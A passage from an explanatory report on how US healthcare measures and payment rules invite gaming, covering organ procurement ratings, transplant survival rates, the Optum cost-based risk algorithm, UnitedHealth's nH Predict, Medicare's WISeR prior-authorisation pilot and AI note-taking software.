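The measures leave out harm to potential donors. Suppose an organisation has 110 donors among 1,000 potential donors, a rate of 11 per cent. If another patient recovers and goes home, that patient is not counted and the rate stays the same. If the patient dies and donates, the rate rises to 111 out of 1,001, or 11.09 per cent. Each extra donation raises the rate slightly, and there is no deduction for continuing procurement too long. The examples in the older rules on "adverse events" also left out injury to potential donors. They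 were a disease passed to a recipient, delivery of the wrong organ or one with the wrong blood type, and the avoidable loss of a suitable donor.

That shows an incentive, but not that anyone acted on it. The Kentucky case happened in 2021, before the rule took effect in August 2022. The date alone does not rule out the ratings as a cause, because organisations had known about them since December 2020 and the number of research pancreases doubled in 2021. But Kentucky Organ Donor Affiliates showed little sign of using research pancreases to raise its rating. Its research pancreases increased by 10 per cent between 2021 and 2022, the smallest rise among the ten organisations in the Senate inquiry, while Donor Alliance in Colorado reported a rise of 6,400 per cent.

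Financial motives are another possible explanation. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Second Tax-Exempt Organ Procurement Organization Under Investigation by Ways & Means Committee* (2026) lists allegations against Network for Hope, including that it billed Medicare improperly and pursued unusable organs in order to sell tissue for profit. Those motives would exist without any rating. To separate the effects of money and ratings, researchers would have to compare halted donations before and after 2020, or between organisations near a tier boundary and those far from one. The federal review began with cases from 2021 and made no such comparison. It is plausible that the ratings endangered these patients, but the evidence so far is thin.

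CMS's 2026 proposal would require organisations to look for ways to recover more organs from "medically complex" donors, a group that includes everyone who donates after circulatory death. But it would also define unsound medical practices, including failures in evaluating potential donors, as grounds for urgent decertification.

### One-year survival after a transplant

The worry in Kentucky was that staff had prepared a patient for death too soon, whereas doctors at a hospital in Newark, New Jersey, kept a patient alive for the sake of a survival rate.

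Federal rules that took effect in 2007 made one-year survival a condition of Medicare approval for transplant programmes. Statisticians used the condition of the patients and the organs to calculate how many deaths to expect. A programme failed if its deaths exceeded the expected number by more than three, were more than 1.5 times that number, and exceeded it by a statistically significant amount. A programme with 100 transplants and 10 expected deaths would pass with 15 deaths and fail with 16. A patient who died a day after the first anniversary of the transplant counted as a survivor.

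Darryl Young received a new heart at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in September 2018, but he suffered severe brain damage and never woke up. In October 2019 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported on recordings of staff meetings. In one of them, the programme's director said that they needed to keep Young alive until at least 30 June 2019 so that his death would not appear in the next federal report on survival. The director called this unethical but practical, because the programme could not save anyone if it was shut down. The staff had not offered the family the option of comfort-only care. Federal inspectors later concluded that the programme had put patients in immediate jeopardy, and the hospital disputed some of their findings.

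This case comes closer to reward hacking than most hospital gaming, because the treatment that protected the programme's one-year survival rate was a burden on the patient, and the director said the rate was the reason for it. However, the case is evidence about only one programme. If the practice were widespread, deaths should cluster just after the first anniversary of transplant, as departures from English emergency departments clustered just before the four-hour limit.

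Broader evidence suggests that programmes became cautious about whom they treated. Schold and colleagues (2013) studied 203 American kidney programmes. The 46 that had received a poor survival rating later performed an average of 22 fewer transplants, while the others performed about eight more. Some of that decline may have been desirable, since a programme with problems ought to slow down while it fixes them. But the poorly rated programmes also made less use of kidneys that had spent a long time in storage. Dolgin and colleagues (2016) found that after the 2007 rules, liver programmes removed more patients from their waiting lists as too sick for a transplant, without any improvement in one-year survival. Patients who never receive a transplant are not counted in the survival rate for recipients, so their deaths do not lower it.

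Much of this caution may have been unnecessary even from the programmes' point of view. Snyder and colleagues (2016) found that kidney programmes that used more high-risk organs were no more likely to receive a poor rating, because the calculation adjusted for the risk. Programmes with poor ratings also did worse than expected with low-risk kidneys. Even so, doctors who feared losing their programme's approval turned away organs that would not have endangered it.

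CMS first loosened the test in 2016 by raising the ratio from 1.5 to 1.85, so the programme in the example would fail at 19 deaths instead of 16. In September 2019 it dropped the survival requirement for programmes seeking renewed approval, though not for new ones. CMS acknowledged that the requirement had led programmes to avoid some patients and leave usable organs untransplanted. It announced the change a few days before ProPublica published its story, so the Newark case did not prompt the change.

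The national transplant network, which reviews programmes separately, still measures survival. Between 2022 and 2024, it replaced its single one-year test with four measures. Two cover the survival of transplanted organs, one for the first 90 days and one for the rest of the first year. The other two track how often a programme accepts the organs it is offered and how many of its patients die before receiving a transplant. A programme can now also draw scrutiny for turning down too many organs or neglecting patients on its waiting list.

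Medicare has also begun to pay some hospitals for doing more kidney transplants. Under its Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model, a hospital receives a score out of 100, in which the number of transplants carries the most weight. PolicyRisk gives the formula for a bonus:

bonus = (score − 60) / 40 × $15,000 × number of Medicare transplants

A hospital that scores 80 and performs 50 transplants on Medicare patients would receive $375,000. From the second year, a score below 40 can lead to a penalty. Because a volume target could encourage hospitals to accept unsuitable organs, the score also includes the survival of transplanted kidneys. In December 2025 CMS proposed adjusting the survival measure for recipient and donor characteristics. It also proposed that hospitals tell Medicare patients twice a year how many organs they had turned down on the patients' behalf, and why. The final version,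 CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026.

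## An algorithm that used cost to measure need

In American care management, health systems used software to find the people who most needed extra help, but the software ranked them by the predicted cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The measure failed patients even though nobody was trying to influence it, unlike the figures that hospital managers, clerks and transplant doctors could improve by changing what they did.

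### Predicting need from bills

Care-management programmes give patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These services are expensive, so health systems want to reserve them for the patients who would benefit most. Because that is hard to know in advance, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software to predict those needs.

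A predictive model learns from past cases whose outcome, called the label, is already recorded. But health data contain "no variable available called 'future health needs'", as Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency doctor and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024). The data do contain exact costs, because insurers pay the bills, so developers used the next year's total spending as the label. Spending is a decent proxy on average, because sick people generally need more care.

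American health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Against Predictive Optimization* identifies the one in the 2019 study as ImpactPro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The tool used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict spending the following year.

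### Sicker patients with the same score

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores and label of the one they studied, along with the medical records of the people it scored. The data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

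At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Health measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No real model would be expected to achieve that, because the simulation used information about patients' illnesses that nobody had when the software scored them.

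### Why the model passed its own tests

A standard test of a predictive model is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. Let R be the risk score, C the next year's cost and H the number of active chronic conditions, and let E stand for an average. The study found that

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

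In the top 5 per cent of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Judged by cost, which it was trained to predict, the model treated both groups almost equally, and if anything slightly underestimated costs for Black patients.

Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so they should have scored much higher. Their average score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. A comparison of average scores would not have raised suspicion either, because the software seemed to give Black patients a little more priority.

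Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone in the study was insured. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

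Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. Patient A lives near the hospital, has paid sick leave and sees a cardiologist regularly. Patient B works shifts without sick leave, lives two bus rides away and misses half the appointments. A's care costs $6,500 a year and B's costs $4,700. The health system refers anyone with a predicted cost above $5,500 to a doctor for possible enrolment.

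| Information the model uses | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Average error | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | $5,600 | $5,600 | $900 | A and B |
| Diagnoses and past bills | $6,500 | $4,700 | $0 | A only |

The second model excludes B because it predicts cost perfectly. The underlying problem, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, is that "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper". If B later has a heart attack, the hospital bill will raise B's score, but only after the kind of emergency the programme was supposed to prevent.

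### Choosing a different label

Total cost is a questionable label even for a health system that cares only about its budget. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. There was still a reasonable case for using cost, because the programmes are partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

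Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
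|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model trained to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. Its patients accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but for almost as much of the avoidable costs as the cost model's patients. A health system using it could have reached far more of its sick Black patients while missing only slightly more of the spending it might have prevented.

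Doctors could have corrected the scores when they decided whom to enrol, but did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9 per cent.

The researchers contacted the developer only after they had finished their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the developer then kept the same data and training process but trained the algorithm to predict an index that combined health and cost, instead of cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction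 of 84 per cent.

Changing the label improved the scores impressively, but the study did not test whether patients became healthier. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health, which the test also measured. A diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor. Patients with very poor access to care may have few recorded conditions as well as low costs, so the new index could still underestimate their needs. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that a label "may record undertesting rather than disease".

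### Does a bad label count as reward hacking?

A reader could reasonably object that the developer just chose a bad label. The software did not find a trick, and nobody manipulated the bills. Goodhart's law predicts that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, but the relation between cost and need was already distorted before anyone built the model.

As in CAST, the absence of intent does not rule out reward hacking. In the two-patient example, optimisation itself causes the harm, because B was safe with the crude model and lost out when the predictions improved. Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point about their data, writing that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can spread existing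 bias more widely, and that this is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap between what an algorithm predicts and what its users hope for, in software that learns from human behaviour more generally.

The harder condition to meet is that patients must end up worse off than before. The 2019 study did not examine how the hospital chose patients before it had the software. If doctors used to overlook even more of their sick Black patients, the algorithm may have been an improvement despite being badly biased. The study shows that a better label was available and that many patients lost out because it wasn't used. The case has the mechanism of reward hacking, but there is no proof that patients were better off before the software.

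### Labels chosen because the data were available

Optum's data allowed for a better label, but other developers have built models when no good label was available. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) analysed ten recent studies in which researchers had built models that use the text of medical records to support clinical decisions. Three of the ten had a label that could not serve the clinical goal.

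Abdel-Hafez and colleagues (2023) wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists faster and in line with a hospital's official priority criteria. Their label was the priority staff had given each past referral, which did not always follow those criteria, and correcting the old records by hand would have taken too long. De Hond and colleagues (2024) hoped to detect depression earlier in cancer patients, because doctors often miss it. But their label was a recorded diagnosis, so patients whose depression doctors had missed counted as not depressed. As with cost, patients who had received too little attention appeared to need less. Fudickar and colleagues (2024) wanted to match people with low back pain to the best treatment, but they knew only which treatment each person had been referred for, not whether it had worked.

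All three teams discussed the problem in their papers but continued because the data could support other goals they had. The first two had wanted to make decisions both better and faster, and now concentrated on speed. Neither discussed whether faster decisions were worth having if they were no better. The back pain team concentrated on the technical question of whether text from the records made the predictions more accurate. That can be a useful finding, but it doesn't help patients get the right treatment if the model is predicting the wrong thing.

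The abstracts barely indicated this. The one on back pain referred to "suggesting optimal treatments", though the model could only predict referrals. The other two were literally accurate but left out the flaw in the label. A hospital manager who read only the abstracts could easily have concluded that all three tools did what their developers had first intended.

Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of ten is too small to show how common this is. These were also research models, not commercial products like Optum's. They recommend that developers decide in advance what result would make them stop, and that researchers report a tool's value to patients separately from its scientific interest. They also want more investment in data designed for a clinical goal. For back pain, that would mean following patients long enough to find out which treatments helped.

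### Rules since 2019

In February 2024 Obermeyer told a Senate hearing that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use. Many developers still described their cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Ron Wyden, who chaired the hearing, complained that the US health department did not really oversee such systems, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026).

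Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the algorithm predicts, and that those predictions be tested on independent data. The testing would not require access to the algorithm's inner workings. He compared the proposal to drug regulation, in which a company must name the main outcome its drug is supposed to improve and then test for it in a trial. Obermeyer has an interest in the idea because he co-founded a company that offers such testing, although it does so for free.

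Regulators have so far concentrated on discrimination. In early 2024, CMS told private Medicare insurers to make sure, before using an algorithm, that it would not introduce or worsen bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. A broader federal rule, issued in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in health programmes that receive federal money. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* says the rule covers tools that assess patients' health or their eligibility for care, including paper flowcharts.

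Under the rule, organisations that use the tools must make reasonable efforts to identify them and to reduce the risk of discrimination. They had to comply by May 2025. The American College of Radiology noted that changing priorities and a reorganisation at the health department had left the department's enforcement plans unclear. A federal court struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity in October 2025, but the department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remained in force.

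None of this bans cost as a label, although a health system that uses a cost-based score may have to show that it has looked for bias. What it finds will depend on the outcome it checks. ImpactPro, for example, would have passed a test for racial bias in predicted costs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Adebamowo and colleagues want ethics committees, journals and regulators to ask about the target before they consider any measure of fairness, but in September 2026 that was still a proposal.

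## Algorithms that decide what care an insurer pays for

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind ImpactPro, also owns naviHealth, whose software forecasts how long older patients will need rehabilitation. Families have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used those forecasts to stop paying for care too early, which the company denies. In a separate pilot that began in January 2026, Medicare gives technology companies a share of the money it saves when they refuse requests for treatment. In both systems, refusing care saves the same amount of money whether or not the patient needed it.

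### How a forecast became a target

After a fracture or a stroke, many older people leave hospital too weak to live at home and spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility. If they belong to Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, their insurer pays for the stay and can stop paying. In July 2019, UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, which compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

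A forecast like this helps the facility estimate when a bed will be free and helps the family plan when to arrange help at home. But in 2023 the news site STAT reported on internal documents in which naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. According to Potter, a longstanding critic of insurers, employees who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor advised.

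Such a target is dangerous even if the forecasts are good. Suppose that 100 patients with similar injuries all receive a forecast of 20 days, which is exactly their average need.

| Days of care needed | Patients | Days lost per patient if payment stops on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 |

One per cent of 20 days is less than five hours, so staff would have to end every stay on day 20 to meet the target for each patient. A quarter of the patients would then leave before they had recovered, ten of them only halfway through their recovery. Together they would lose 350 days of care. The tool could only prevent this if it could predict which patients would recover slowly. A more accurate average would not help, because the harm comes from how much recovery times vary around the average.

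The insurer saves money if fast patients go home when they are ready and slow ones leave on day 20, which cuts the total from 2,000 days to 1,650. It would save nothing if it also kept the fast patients until day 20, since they would use 350 days they didn't need. If the developer then added the slow patients' shortened stays to the database, the forecast for the next 100 patients like these would fall to 16.5 days.

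The target may have applied to the average of an employee's cases instead of to each patient. That would be easier to meet, because short stays could offset long ones, but 1 per cent would still be too strict. If an employee handled 100 patients drawn at random from this distribution and let each stay exactly as long as necessary, the average would fall within 1 per cent of the forecast only about one time in five. An employee whose average was too high by chance could most easily lower it by ending the longest stays.

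### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action in Minnesota. The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm called nH Predict overrode doctors' judgement and cut off care that patients needed.

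The strongest public evidence of a change at UnitedHealth is an investigation that a Senate subcommittee's majority staff published in October 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for rehabilitation and similar care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth brought in a new company, its staff and its software together, so any of them could have caused the increase. The denial rate also does not separate patients who still needed care from those who were ready to leave.

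UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that decisions about medical necessity are "made by qualified physicians following CMS guidance — not AI". According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company describes nH Predict as a support tool that considers a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities. The company says it shares the forecasts with care providers and caregivers to help them plan the patient's recovery.

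In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let them continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The case is about who made those decisions, so a ruling for either side may not establish whether patients were refused care they needed.

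UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. In March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth, and the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommend how long care should last. It excludes the tool's source code, data and underlying medical guidelines. Elkins left the central question, whether nH Predict decides coverage, for later in the case.

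The staff records may be more informative than the source code would have been. A doctor may have signed every refusal while employees under pressure to match the forecast chose which cases the doctor saw and when, in which case both sides' accounts would be partly true.

The case is still far from a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. In its amended answer, filed three days later, UnitedHealth denies any liability.

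### The "90 per cent error rate"

The families' complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Social media posts often cite the first figure as nH Predict's error rate. If UnitedHealth refused 100,000 patients, the alleged rates would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with 99,800 refusals never reviewed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

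People with strong cases and determined relatives are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90 per cent figure is likely too high for refusals in general. An appeal can also succeed because of a document the first reviewer never saw. But some of the patients with the best cases will have been too ill or confused to appeal.

Potter cites figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers, which made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for advance approval in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. The share of refusals appealed is 60 times that in the first set of figures, but the success rate is only slightly lower. If only the few strongest cases could win, it should be much lower. This suggests that many of the refusals nobody appeals are wrong too, although the comparison is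 rough because these figures cover many insurers and every kind of care.

Rare appeals also weaken the main financial deterrent to wrongful refusals. With 180 of 100,000 refusals reversed, the insurer keeps the savings from 99.8 per cent of them. At the appeal and reversal rates for Medicare Advantage as a whole, it would still keep the savings from about 90 per cent.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

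Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In 2023 it handled fewer than 400,000 such requests, or about one for every hundred members, compared with nearly two per member in Medicare Advantage. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot due to run until the end of 2031, extends this requirement to 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal.

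The government has a reasonable argument for checking some of these services. Traditional Medicare pays for each service separately, which rewards doctors for providing more. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and that the health department's inspector general found unusual billing patterns and several cases of fraud. Unnecessary procedures can also hurt patients, so correctly refusing to pay for one may protect the patient as well as the budget.

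Most of the increase in spending on skin substitutes came from higher prices, which advance approval does not directly affect. The average payment rose from $2,300 to $21,200, while use rose by 84 per cent. In January 2026 CMS introduced a fixed national price, which it expects to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 per cent. The best example of waste in the pilot therefore already had a simpler remedy than advance approval. Spending on the other services in the pilot hardly grew between 2019 and 2024.

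One company handles each state. A doctor can send it a request before treatment and should normally get an answer within three days. A doctor who treats the patient without asking must send it the medical records afterwards, and Medicare holds back payment until the company has reviewed them. Either way, the company's software and clinicians check whether the treatment meets Medicare's existing rules.

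### What a refusal is worth

Medicare pays its regular claims contractors the cost of their reviews. It pays the WISeR companies only for refusals. For a refused request, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out this calculation:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that state when a patient receives the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's regular contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the pilot did not produce those savings. The quality multiplier is 100 per cent for a company that earns at least 85 per cent of the available quality points, 95 per cent for one that earns 60 to 84 per cent, and 90 per cent for any lower score.

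Medicare spent an average of $17,200 on each nerve stimulator service in 2024, according to KFF. With that as the benchmark, an assumed discount of 10 per cent and a full quality score, a refusal earns the company

$17,200 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $3,870

An approval earns nothing. At the lowest quality score, a refusal still earns $3,483.

In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS argues that several rules discourage wrongful refusals, including unlimited resubmissions, audits and a limit of one payment per patient for each service. The company earns nothing if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days of the first decision, and it has to repay the money if the doctor or patient later wins an appeal. It also pays to review every resubmission.

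The effect of these rules depends largely on how many wrongful refusals doctors and patients challenge. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for nerve stimulators, and 200 of them do not meet Medicare's rules. The company could refuse only those 200. If it also refused 100 requests that do meet Medicare's rules, it would fall to the lowest quality score.

| Company's decisions | Justified refusals | Wrongful refusals that stand | Payment per refusal | Total |
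|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the 200 | 200 | 0 | $3,870 | $774,000 |
| Refuses 100 more, and doctors overturn 90 | 200 | 10 | $3,483 | $731,430 |
| Refuses 100 more, and doctors overturn 50 | 200 | 50 | $3,483 | $870,750 |

Wrongful refusals lose the company money if doctors overturn nearly all of them. If half stand, the company earns almost $97,000 more, less the cost of handling resubmissions. It breaks even when about 22 wrongful refusals stand, equal to 11 per cent of the number of justified refusals. The multiplier stops falling once the quality score is below 60 per cent, so a company already below that level because it is slow does not reduce its multiplier further by wrongly refusing more requests.

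The safeguards therefore give only partial protection. They work best for hospitals with staff who can resubmit every request, and worst for small practices and patients who give up. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, which would be a much stronger deterrent than losing 10 per cent, but it must first detect the wrongful refusals.

The 120-day limit leaves another gap. If a company refuses a request on 1 March and the doctor tries again on 1 July, the second request counts as new under the guide. The company can keep its payment for the first refusal even if it approves the second request. The guide also seems to allow another payment if the company refuses again, although CMS's summary says there will be only one payment per patient for each service.

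The company can earn as much by refusing a request over missing paperwork as by refusing an unnecessary operation. It may refuse a request that has technical errors or too little documentation, and it gets paid if nobody successfully resubmits or appeals.

From July 2026, doctors and suppliers who make at least ten requests and have at least 90 per cent of them approved no longer need to request approval. This should spare careful doctors a lot of work. But the company reviewing the requests earns nothing from exempt doctors, and its decisions determine who qualifies. A doctor who makes exactly ten requests will not qualify if the company refuses two of them.

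### A clinician's signature

CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal before the insurer issues it. This review should catch obvious mistakes, and it makes refusing a request more work than approving one. It is a weak safeguard if the clinician merely confirms the software's recommendation.

A lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, describes an extreme version. According to the complaint, a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches at about one per second. Cigna is fighting the suit. At that speed a doctor could refuse 3,600 claims an hour and could not have read any of the patients' records, yet a doctor would have approved every refusal. (Software that automatically lowers the billing codes on a claim also affects payments, but that is mainly a dispute over how much a doctor earns for care already given.)

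The WISeR guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. CMS could test whether the review is a real check on the software by measuring how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. It could also give some clinicians the records without the software's recommendation and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who saw it.

### The first year

EFF, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot and has published about 1,000 pages of them. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). The high refusal rates are consistent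 with the financial incentive, but the totals cannot rule out that doctors did not yet know which documents to send, or that the treatments really were unnecessary.

The delays look more like the result of a rushed start than of the payment formula, since a company earns nothing from an unanswered request. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In New Jersey, CMS counted 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. In Arizona, the company Zyter had sent no decision letters by late February, which it blamed on technical problems and a compressed timetable. Innovaccer, in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

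Refusals can harm patients whatever their cause. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former postman in Washington state with severe back pain. Virtix refused his steroid injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. While he waited, he could not drive or leave the house. After the injection, he could walk again. Because the approval came within 120 days, the payment rules should have taken back Virtix's fee for the refusal, but they do little about the wait.

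Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, and the hospitals that supplied her figures would benefit financially if it ended, but their reports are consistent with CMS's own records. The University of Washington's hospitals said answers took 15 to 20 days on average. A survey of 16 hospitals in the state found that waits had grown from about two weeks to between four and eight, though Cantwell's report is inconsistent about whether this was the wait for approval or for the procedure itself.

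None of this amounts to an evaluation, because CMS's letters to the companies do not show how many patients went without care they needed, and complaints cannot show how many avoided a useless procedure. A proper comparison should be possible, since CMS chose the six states partly for how easily researchers could compare them with neighbouring states under the same regular contractors. It would need to measure patients' pain, function and later treatment as well as spending, because a fall in spending could reflect either less waste or less of the care patients need.

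Congress has so far left the pilot running. The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to block its funding, but the final spending law omitted the ban. The committee approved another ban in June 2026, in a bill that later stalled. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The current temporary funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try again to add a ban to the law that replaces it.

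The risk to patients would grow if CMS expanded the pilot. KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year, since about 207,500 people in the six states used these services in 2024. But a June 2025 CMS planning document obtained by EFF lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A delay of several weeks would be far more dangerous for a patient with cancer than for most patients now in the pilot.

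## AI note-taking and payment for recorded illness

The patient's record largely determines how much an insurer pays for covered care. In the United States, a note that describes a more complicated patient usually earns the doctor or hospital more, and a note that lists more illnesses earns a private Medicare plan more. Software now drafts many of these notes from a recording of the visit. Early studies link this software to higher bills but cannot establish whether the notes have become more accurate or just bring in more money.

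### How a note becomes a payment

Insurers pay for most visits to a doctor by level, from 1 for the simplest to 5 for the most complex. Since 2021 the level has depended on how difficult the doctor's decisions were or how much time the visit took. If a doctor renews prescriptions for a patient's stable diabetes and stable high blood pressure, a note covering both conditions supports level 4, but a note that mentions only the diabetes supports level 3. In Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes, who runs research at the analytics company Trilliant Health, uses $100 and $130 as example prices for two levels. At those prices, a doctor with 2,000 visits a year who moved a tenth of them up one level would bring in another $6,000.

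Medicare pays the private plans in Medicare Advantage a sum for each member that rises with the illnesses on the member's record from the year before. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes in 2022:

$6,726 (age and sex) + $1,284 (diabetes) = $8,010

If someone also records vascular disease, the plan receives another $3,620, for a total of $11,630. The diagnosis must come from a hospital or a face-to-face visit, and the medical record must support it, but the payment does not depend on any treatment.

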